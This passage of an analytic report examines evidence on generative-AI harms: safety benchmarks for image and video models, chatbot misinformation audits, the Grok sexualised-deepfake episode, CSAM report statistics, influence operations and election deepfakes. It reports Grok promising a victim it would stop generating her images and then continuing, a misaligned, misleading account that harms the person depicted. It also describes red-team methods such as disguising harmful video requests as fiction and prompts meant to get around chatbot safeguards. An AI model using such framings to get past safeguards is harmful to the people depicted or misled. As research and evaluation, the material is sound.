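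Lee and colleagues asked for the same harmful scenes in several ways. When users combined several uploaded pictures instead of describing the scene in words, GPT-5's rate of harmful output rose from 26 to 35 per cent. The rate for the open model OmniGen2 fell from 56 to 26 per cent, probably because the task was too difficult for the model.

### Harmless things that become harmful together

A test can separate caution from lack of skill by checking whether the model drew what the prompt asked for. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with TwoHamsters, a benchmark of about 20,000 prompts. The prompts are based on 51 pairs of things that are harmless separately but convey something harmful in one picture, such as a syringe next to white powder, which suggests drug use. A language model proposed pairs while role-playing people of different faiths,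 ages and occupations, and experts chose the final list.

An automatic evaluator then checked each picture for both things and for the harmful meaning. FLUX.1 drew both things in 99.35 per cent of its pictures, and only 1.57 per cent of its pictures avoided the harmful meaning. Among the pictures that contained both things, 0.93 per cent avoided it. About two-fifths of FLUX.1's few safe pictures were safe only because at least one of the two things was missing. Across the 13 models, those that followed prompts more faithfully tended to fail to avoid the harmful meaning more often.

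These failures are a form of concept composition, but the harm arises from how people interpret the combination. A filter that checks each word or object separately will find nothing wrong. Some of the interpretations are debatable. The benchmark treats a child in an amusement arcade as underage gambling, although many parents would consider that an ordinary outing. The researchers also had a language model write the prompts to bring out the harmful meaning of each pair, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often someone would produce such a picture by accident.

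### Violent pictures and videos

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, prompts for weapons and conflict succeeded 83 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and prompts for blood 68 to 95 per cent. *Haste Makes Waste?* used violent prompts from the same collection on fast versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX and reported much lower rates, 56 and 60 per cent. Its tests used a different judge, and its basic rate seems to count only one attempt per prompt, so the lower rates do not mean that the fast versions are safer. The paper also found that generating a picture in fewer steps makes violent output more likely.

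*Haste Makes Waste?* also reports an "@5" figure, which presumably counts a prompt if any of five pictures is violent. The figure was 75 per cent for one model and 80 per cent for the other. If every prompt had the same 56 per cent chance of producing a violent picture at each attempt, 98 per cent of prompts would produce at least one in five attempts. Some prompts must therefore almost never produce one, as in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues.

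*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven video generators with 780 prompts in 13 categories, including violence and weapons. The four open models never refused, and 34 to 46 per cent of direct requests led to harmful videos. For the three closed services, the rate ranged from 8 per cent for Amazon's Nova Reel to 52 per cent for Pika, so a closed service is not always safer. Two of the paper's authors work for Amazon.

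Potter and colleagues also disguised the requests, for instance as fiction. The closed services refused fewer of these, but six of the seven models produced less harmful video than they had for the undisguised requests. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following more complicated prompts. A model that follows prompts better might therefore produce more harmful video on the same test. The exception was Nova Reel, whose refusals fell from 81 to 46 per cent and whose rate of harmful video rose from 8 to 11 per cent.

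Violence was also the hardest category to judge. GPT-4o judged each video from ten frames, and two researchers reviewed 435 of its verdicts. They agreed with it 96 per cent of the time on nudity but only 72 per cent on violence and weapons. These figures are rough because 435 verdicts across 13 categories is only about 33 per category. But if GPT-4o is wrong about violence more than a quarter of the time, a difference of a few percentage points between two models' violence rates means little.

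Other video tests handle failed and refused requests differently. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) scores each video's quality as well as its safety, because a safety score means little if the model cannot follow the prompt. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean test, found that Google's Veo 2 rarely produced extremely unsafe video, but nobody checked the automated video ratings against human ratings.

*ICAT* (2026), a test of how well video models predict physical danger, leaves refusals out of its scores, although they were one of the largest differences between Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Veo refused 2.1 per cent of requests and Sora refused 42 per cent. The testers retried and reworded the requests Sora refused until they had 7,272 videos from each system, and the scores cover only those videos.

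### Chatbots and false news claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims spreading online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three kinds of prompt NewsGuard uses. In a neutral prompt, the tester asks about the claim without taking a side. In a leading prompt, the tester assumes the claim is true and asks for details. In a malicious prompt, the tester tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards, as someone who wanted to spread the claim might.

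According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18 per cent of their answers in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which the chatbots had since adopted and which led them to unreliable sites.

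The fall in refusals makes the change look worse than it was. If every response that was neither false nor a refusal was correct, the share of correct responses rose from 51 to 65 per cent. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent, which is worse but far from double. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

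NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28 per cent for 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May with the same number of chatbots, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

Both 2026 audits used only ten false claims. With three prompts for each claim, a chatbot's score would be based on 30 answers. The individual scores from August 2025 are also consistent with 30 answers, since Gemini's increase from 7 to 17 per cent would mean five false answers instead of two. The overall rate covers about 300 answers, but these are not independent, because several chatbots can get the same claim wrong when it has few reliable sources. The claims also change with the news, so a new set may be harder or easier than the last.

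NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results, because evidence that chatbots are unreliable could help it sell its ratings. Readers have to leave their contact details to get the full reports, and the same page invites them to ask about working with the company. The figures may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to look for tests that someone else has helped to design and analyse.

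NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a test from the summer of 2026. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions, half neutral and half leading, about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. NewsGuard put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access, and NPR analysed the answers. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked the leading question of why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise.

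NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it was right at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the correct conclusion. It counted muddled answers as failures. For example, one answer from Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

NPR and NewsGuard reported similar failure rates under conflicting headlines. NPR described the chatbots as doing "surprisingly well" with a failure rate of about 25 per cent, while NewsGuard had presented a rate of just over 28 per cent as a problem.

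| Test | Chatbots | False or failed answers, per cent | Malicious prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | 35 | Yes |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | over 28 | Probably |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | about 25 | No |

NPR left out malicious prompts and tested fewer chatbots, which probably lowered its failure rate, but it also counted muddled answers as failures, which raised the rate. The difference between 28 and 25 per cent is therefore poor evidence that chatbots improved in 2026.

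NPR also compared chatbots with search engines. It counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative at all, and a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the narrative. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the narratives in most cases. Google objected that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

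### HAVOC: completing passages from the web

The chatbots in these audits had finished their safety training. Mendu and colleagues tested six base models from 2024 (three sizes of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2 and one of Mistral), which had learned to continue text but had not been fine-tuned as chatbots. They used HAVOC, a benchmark of 10,376 passages from web pages. They cut each passage off at the point most likely to lead to harmful text and had the models continue it. On average, 26.7 per cent of the outputs were harmful.

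The rate depended heavily on the opening of the passage. It was 76 per cent after toxic openings and 12 per cent after all others, including those that only discussed a harm. After entirely safe openings, it was just under 10 per cent. These figures imply that about 23 per cent of the openings were toxic. If half had been toxic, the same models would have scored about 44 per cent.

The 76 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because the judge, GPT-4o, labelled the opening and the continuation together. If the opening already promotes a harm, GPT-4o may correctly label the whole passage toxic even when the tested model adds nothing harmful. The results for safe and topical openings are better evidence of what the models contributed. However, even those passages were chosen and cut to provoke harmful text, and most people never use the models in this form.

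### Everyday use and the causes of failure

To estimate harm in everyday use, we need to know how often people send each kind of prompt. If only one prompt in a hundred were hostile, the model that Friedrich and colleagues trained on their original dataset would produce about 1.1 per cent unsafe pictures, instead of the 20.6 per cent in their test. Roughly four-fifths of the unsafe pictures would come from harmless prompts, though the judge might have flagged many of these wrongly. Results from hostile prompts are more useful for estimating what a determined user could obtain.

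The results of testing finished products can also have several causes. *ICAT* points out that Veo 3.1 rewrites every prompt, which testers cannot turn off, and that Sora 2 runs within its provider's safety system. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) isolates the seven image models it tests by switching off all external safety mechanisms, but their behaviour still reflects both their training data and any safety training they received.

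For chatbots, web search is another possible cause. Between NewsGuard's 2024 and 2025 audits, the chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions, and their developers updated the underlying models. To measure the effect of search alone, testers would have to test the same chatbot on the same claims with search on and off.

The false narratives in the NPR test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the testers collected the answers in mid-July. Many of the narratives were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, so most failures likely came from pages found by search or from accepting a false premise. NPR also found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

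The base models tested in HAVOC had neither web search nor a provider's filters, so neither could have caused the harmful continuations. But without matching models trained on cleaner text, nobody can tell how much of the 12 per cent rate of harmful continuations after non-toxic openings came from harmful pages in the training data.

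## Sexual images of real people: incident counts and victim surveys

Researchers estimate how many sexual fakes people have made by counting the images in circulation or surveying possible victims. Most tools for making such images work in private, so outsiders have little to count. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception in the winter of 2025–26 because it posted its images publicly on X, the social network xAI owned.

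### From one-click editing to regulators' investigations

In 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image generator with what Fortune (2026) describes as a "spicy mode" for adult content. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X gave users a one-click feature for altering real photographs. They could also ask Grok's public account to change a picture someone else had posted, and the account would post the result publicly.

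Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before these posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a fourteenfold increase. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or pose them sexually. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary X users.

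By 6 January the European Commission had denounced Grok, and officials in France, India, Malaysia and Brazil were calling for investigations. X then limited image generation to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and 9 January according to The Independent, a difference that may reflect time zones. The number of images dropped, but Futurism reported that paying users could still get Grok to undress people in images. On 14 January X added technical restrictions and announced that nobody could prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

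Governments acted before the second set of restrictions. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access around 11 January, and Indonesia later restored it. Futurism reported that the two countries had blocked all of X, while other reports said they had blocked only Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. When X announced its new restrictions, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but kept the investigation open to find out "what went wrong".

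The January restrictions covered Grok's account on X, but not its website and app. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, found that people could still use the website and app to make far more explicit pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding Grok images of people it suspected were minors, and it passed these images to the French authorities. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok would still undress men in pictures.

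Journalists kept finding new images for months. According to Social Media Today, Reuters could still get nude deepfakes from Grok in early February. NBC News later found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of real people that users had posted on X within a month, many of pop stars or actors. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a similar investigation by WIRED, after which xAI removed the pictures WIRED found.

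These reporters were looking for examples and did not estimate a total. Still, they found dozens in a month, whereas Grok was posting at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in early January, so the restrictions very probably reduced the abuse on X a great deal. Nobody outside xAI knows how the number of images people made privately in the app changed.

Official investigations have been slow. Ofcom's was still open on 14 October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and complaint handling, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover it.

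The European Commission had also not reached a decision when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed the case on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

### Three measurements

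The New York Times, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) measured how many of Grok's pictures were sexual. Musk had sued the CCDH, a campaign group, in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the lawsuit, and an appeal was pending in January.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January, then 13–14 January |
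| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000 | About 20,000 in the first period |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65 per cent | At least 41 per cent | About half, then below 10 per cent |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures, so anyone can check the scaling. The group classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, or 64.975 per cent. Its published totals imply that Grok made about 4.62 million images in the period, and

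0.64975 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 others. With a random sample this large, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction (the usual 95 per cent range), or 1 per cent of the total.

The estimate for children uses the same multiplier but is based on only 101 images (101 × 231 ≈ 23,300). Chance has a much larger effect with so few images, and the 95 per cent range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, or about a fifth either way.

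Mistakes about age could matter even more. The CCDH used software to help analyse the images and checked them by hand, but nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered picture. If a third of the 101 were really young-looking adults, the estimate would drop to about 16,000. Mistaking children for adults would have a larger effect, because the sample contained so many more apparent adults. If the checkers had done so in only 1 per cent of the other 12,894 sexualised images, they would have missed 129 children, and the estimate should have been about 53,000. It is fairly safe to conclude that Grok published many thousands of sexualised pictures of children, but the figure of 23,000 is not precise.

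The CCDH's estimate also includes legal images. It called an image sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition covers pictures of people who aren't real or who agreed to the picture, such as Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, so the 3 million are not all non-consensual intimate imagery. Some of the pictures of children may well have been CSAM, but a picture of a child in a swimsuit often would not meet a legal test of sexual explicitness. Ofcom said only that the images "may amount to" CSAM. Vergnolle's article reports "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but that figure is the midpoint of the CCDH's estimate, not the minimum, and it covers all sexualised images of children, not only those that are legally CSAM.

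Conger and colleagues used one model to find pictures of women and a second to judge whether those were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. They applied the resulting share to all 4.4 million images. Their total is lower than the CCDH's partly because they left out men and partly because they set out to be conservative. In AI Forensics' first sample, women made up 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire, according to Computer Weekly. If the same was true of the CCDH's sexualised images, about 53 per cent of all its images showed sexualised women. Leaving out men would then account for about half of the gap between the CCDH's 65 per cent and Conger and colleagues' 41 per cent, which suggests that the two estimates agree better than their totals indicate. Stricter classification would have to explain the rest.

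Only AI Forensics measured the same thing before and after the restrictions. Its second sample came from 13 and 14 January, so the share had already fallen, or was falling, when X announced the stricter rules. The earlier limit, the new safeguards or both could have caused the fall, which also concerns only new pictures. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* cites the CCDH's finding that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample, or about 29 pictures, were still on X on 15 January.

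### What an editing tool needs from its training data

An editing tool can alter a photograph of someone who never appeared in its training data, because the user supplies the photograph and the model has a general ability to redraw clothes and bodies. Removing a person's photographs from the training set would therefore not protect them from such a tool. Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who had criticised the statistics on AI-related reports, pointed out on PBS that people are at risk even if they have no account on X or Grok, because someone else can post their picture or their child's.

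The timing also suggests that the way xAI offered the tool affected its output. Grok's output rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's posts, and the share of people in minimal attire fell by at least four-fifths in the following two weeks. Training an image generator from scratch usually takes longer than that, so a change in the web data is unlikely to explain either shift. The publicity, the ease of use, and the limits that X first left out and then added are more plausible causes. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because several things changed at once and xAI may have fine-tuned the model in the meantime.

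Training data still matters for explicit pictures like those AI Forensics found on Grok's website, since the model must have learned to depict naked bodies. Bikini images are harder to prevent by filtering training data, because a nudity filter would mostly leave in beach photographs and swimwear catalogues, which are ordinary and lawful. Vergnolle also mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM. If they are true, that training may have made the model better at producing explicit images of children, but Grok wouldn't have needed it to put a clothed girl in a bikini.

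In January, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over explicit fake images of herself. In an interview quoted by PBS, she said Grok had confirmed that she did not consent and promised to stop making the images, but then kept making them. Such a promise is not a safeguard, because a language model can generate it without any change to the system that handles the next user's request. Blocking the images would require a check on the uploaded photograph or the finished picture.

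### Nudify services and models of named people

Unlike Grok, a general chatbot, "nudify" websites and apps exist only to make sexual fakes. They turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image. According to Kale and colleagues, who draw on earlier research, the makers of these services optimise open-weight models for removing clothes and swapping faces.

A user can also fine-tune an open-weight model on photographs of one person so that it can depict that person in any scene the user describes. The victim's photographs are then training data, but the user chose them, so filtering the original web data would not have kept them out. If the user shares the model, others can make images of the same person without collecting photographs themselves.

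There is less evidence about how many people these tools affect. Conger and colleagues cite research from Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, on one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. It shut down in 2025.

Conger and colleagues compare this with the millions of pictures from Grok, and the comparison fairly shows how much easier Grok was to use. However, the forum hosted sexual videos that members had chosen to share, while a large part of Grok's total may be single pictures of people in swimwear. Researchers who studied the forum also counted the people depicted, and nobody has published such a count for Grok. Its three million pictures could involve a million victims or far fewer, because users often altered photographs of the same celebrity repeatedly.

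Neither count includes a picture that a teenager makes of a classmate and shows to a few friends. NCMEC, the American reporting hotline, says classmates often make such images. It identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM across 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Surveys can reach victims whom the hotline could not identify.

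### What surveys ask, and whom

The most quoted survey figure comes from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation where several of Kale's co-authors work. Kale and colleagues report Thorn's finding that 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17, about 6 per cent, said someone had made deepfake nude images of them.

A victim survey counts people who believe they are victims. It misses people who never learned that a fake of them was circulating, and it may include people who heard a false rumour of one. A teenager whose photo someone had edited with Grok to show her in a bikini could truthfully answer no to a question about nude images, although the CCDH would have counted the picture. The survey and the Grok estimates therefore measure partly different things, so neither can be used to check the other.

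Two other surveys concern sexual extortion, in which an offender threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim sends money or more images. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender made a fake one to use as the threat. Offenders therefore no longer have to persuade a victim to share anything before extorting them.

In a 2025 Australian survey of young people by Wolbers and colleagues, 41 per cent of those who had experienced sexual extortion said the offender had used digitally manipulated material. Thorn's 2025 figure for American victims was 13 per cent, but it counted only cases in which the offender had used AI. Kale and colleagues report both figures.

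| Survey | Who the percentage describes | What they reported | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, United States | All teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Deepfake nudes of themselves | 6 |
| Thorn, United States | Victims of sexual extortion | The offender used AI to make the material | 13 |
| Wolbers and colleagues, Australia | Young victims of sexual extortion | The material was digitally manipulated | 41 |

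These figures don't show that AI extortion is three times as common in Australia, because "digitally manipulated" also covers a face pasted onto another body with ordinary editing software, and some respondents might even count a crop or a filter. Victims usually have only the picture to go by and may not know how the offender made it. The groups surveyed may also have differed in age and in how they were recruited.

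The 41 per cent is a share of young Australians who had experienced sexual extortion, not of all young Australians. If, for illustration, one young person in ten had experienced sexual extortion, about 4 per cent of young people would be victims of manipulated images.

Most countries have no comparable data. Childlight, an institute that studies child abuse, examined 103 countries and areas for its 2026 index. Only 22 had representative survey data on both offline abuse and abuse through technology, according to Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026).

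### The 8,400 per cent rise

The headline figure from the same index, published in November 2026, was a rise of more than 8,400 per cent in two years in reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI. Childlight used figures from NCMEC, which received about 4,700 such reports in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025. The arithmetic is correct, and the 2025 total no longer includes the million or so reports from Amazon's scans of training data. But EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that the number of reports is not a count of victims or images. Most of these reports do not establish that anyone generated a picture.

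The other categories in NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 are unchanged, except that reports with too little information to say how AI was involved have grown from 133,000 to more than 200,000, around half of the new total. Users generated or possessed AI-made CSAM in less than 2 per cent of all reports, and attempted to generate it in about 7 per cent. In another 36 per cent, users used AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file, which could include uploading an old abuse photograph to a chatbot without creating a new one.

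Fewer than one report in fifty is therefore confirmed to involve AI-generated images. If every attempt and every "engage or alter" report also involved them, the share would be about 45 per cent, and the unclear reports could raise it further. NCMEC gives no such breakdown for 2023, so the growth in AI-generated images alone can't be calculated.

The low starting point also inflates the percentage. NCMEC did not add an option for companies to mark files as AI-generated until October 2023, so they lacked it for most of the baseline year. Childlight cautioned that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed to the rise. It recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two, which would make future comparisons easier.

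The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, counts files that its own analysts have judged to be AI-generated abuse material. Its count rose much more slowly at first, increasing by 14 per cent in 2025 to more than 8,000 images and videos (Euronews, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate had nearly tripled. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

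The IWF's count is a better guide to AI-generated images than Childlight's percentage, because analysts have looked at each file. Like the percentage, it depends on what people report and where analysts look. The analysts label a file as AI-generated if it contains visible mistakes, if the victim says so, or if its maker has left information about how they produced it. As image models make fewer visible mistakes, analysts will probably mistake more AI-generated images for photographs, and the count will fall further below the true number.

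## False news, political deepfakes and violent clips: records of use and experiments on belief

A sexual deepfake can harm the person it shows even if no viewer is fooled, but false news does most of its harm when people see and believe it. The number of fakes generated therefore matters less than how far they spread and whether they change anyone's mind.

### Two influence campaigns exposed in October 2026

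OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran. The company had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

The Russian campaign targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The material they did generate included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). At least some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

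People did much of the other work. Using the invented name Mia Clark, the operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center and paid researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing original research.

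The story that travelled furthest began with an email, and a forger could have run the same scheme before chatbots existed. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

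The Iranian operators relied on ChatGPT more heavily. They invented seven Western journalists, polished long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafted pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. One of the invented journalists published in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, which told NPR that its staff do not review posts there. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles under four of the names, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR.

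Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets, something they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. But Instagram's account information placed one supposed American freelancer in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

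The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rates the spread of such campaigns on a six-point "Breakout Scale". Category 1 covers activity on one platform with no sign of wider spread, such as a campaign of false claims about ChatGPT users' data. Category 2 covers activity on several platforms where OpenAI sees little evidence that real people shared it. OpenAI placed the Iranian comments in Category 2, the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the Russian campaign in Category 5. The Russian campaign is the first at that level that OpenAI has disrupted.

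These ratings measure how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it. One politician's response can raise the rating of a story that few people read. The operators' own reports are poor evidence of success, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI did, however, find the matching articles in the Peruvian and Polish press.

### What an AI company can see

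OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Those that placed stories in real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian campaign built around an elaborate front, a website of copied and misattributed academic work, but the campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

A provider can report only the activity it detects on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other models. Lautman cites invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, paid for both ChatGPT and its competitor Claude. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record with a provider.

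The operations OpenAI catches may also be the careless ones. Linvill thinks the Russian operators were caught partly because they used ChatGPT as a shortcut for their paperwork. The 30 cases are therefore good evidence of how some operators work, but not of how many there are.

### Election deepfakes: deception, satire and cheap edits

The 2024 elections produced the first large collections of political deepfakes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 of them in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which cheap edits and miscaptioned pictures were about seven times as common as AI-generated content. Both collections depended on what journalists and fact-checkers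 had noticed.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, used software to examine 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. The software flagged 5.9 per cent as AI-generated, with rates of 7.9 per cent on X, 3.3 per cent on Reddit and 2.2 per cent on Bluesky. The researchers call every flagged image a deepfake, even if it shows no real person.

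In a test on pictures from the same platforms, the detector correctly passed 99.2 per cent of real images and caught 77.9 per cent of fakes. If it performed equally well on the full collection, the true share *p* satisfies

0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*) = 0.059,

which gives about 6.6 per cent. So the published figure is slightly too low overall, as Livernoche and colleagues say, but roughly one flagged image in eight would still be real. They also found that many of the flagged non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays, which need no AI.

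A second model sorted the flagged posts by apparent purpose. Satire, symbolic political pictures and non-political images made up 49.4 per cent. Livernoche and colleagues call this "most" of the deepfakes, although it is just under half. The rest included propaganda, conspiracy theories, hate, invented news pictures and posts labelled "defamatory" because they mocked or attacked someone. Satire also mocks people, so the harmful half probably includes some satirical posts.

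Flagged images made up 7.9 per cent of the posts on X but received 0.5 per cent of all views, so the average flagged post had about 6 per cent as many views as the average unflagged one. Politically harmful images received 0.1 per cent of all views. One likely reason for the low numbers is that the accounts that posted the most deepfakes usually had few followers. Realistic invented news pictures were rarer than the other harmful categories but got more views.

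Accounts that a language model classed as right-leaning had a higher rate of flagged images (9.2 per cent) than those it classed as left-leaning (3.9 per cent). Much of this gap comes from the platforms they used. Most of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where both groups had rates below 2 per cent. On X, the rates were 9.7 per cent for right-leaning accounts and 6.5 per cent for left-leaning ones.

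The count covers only still images, and one convincing video close to a vote could matter more than thousands of memes. Such a video appeared in Ireland in October 2025, days before the presidential election. It imitated a news bulletin from the broadcaster RTÉ and falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. *CivicBench* (2026), a test of software for detecting AI-generated political video, cites RTÉ's report on AI content in that election among its cases. Connolly won by a wide margin, so the fake did not change the result, though it may have misled some voters.

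### Faked war footage and other violent clips

Fake footage of wars and disasters is the clearest overlap between violent content and misinformation. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's verification team found AI-generated videos of missile strikes and their aftermath. The three most viewed fakes it found had more than 100 million views between them. Accounts also spread misleading footage made without AI, including a popular clip from a flight simulator game that showed a fighter jet being shot down, and old footage of real events presented as new.

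AI-generated scenes of destruction also spread when Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica that October. The news agency AFP found dozens of them, many still carrying the visible watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora.

The 100 million views are consistent with the low figures from Canada. Fact-checkers look for the fakes that spread furthest, while Livernoche and colleagues counted every image that matched their search. A war also creates sudden demand for footage, often before reporters can supply any, whereas an election campaign has plenty of real pictures of the candidates. The view count also doesn't measure how many people believed the fakes, because some viewers were probably sceptical and platforms may count the same person several times.

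Other violent clips don't mislead anyone. In September 2025, 404 Media reported on a YouTube channel of AI-generated videos of women being shot, made with Google's video generator Veo. YouTube removed the channel after the reporters asked about it. A correction or an "AI-generated" label would not have dealt with the problem, because the videos were objectionable whether or not viewers thought the shootings were real.

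### Whether people can recognise a fake

In experiments, people are poor at recognising synthetic media. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did slightly better with video (57 per cent) than with still images (53 per cent).

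Most of those studies used fakes made before the current generators, whose output is probably harder to recognise. On the other hand, participants usually judge files without any context, while someone on a social network can also consider who posted a video and whether any news organisation has confirmed it.

A realistic fake is not necessarily more persuasive than a written lie. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this with several thousand Americans in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). A fake video of a politician convinced many participants that an invented scandal had happened, but the same story in text or audio worked about as well. Participants saw the fake only once, in a survey, so the experiment cannot show whether video spreads more easily than text.

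### Persuasive chatbots and the accuracy of their claims

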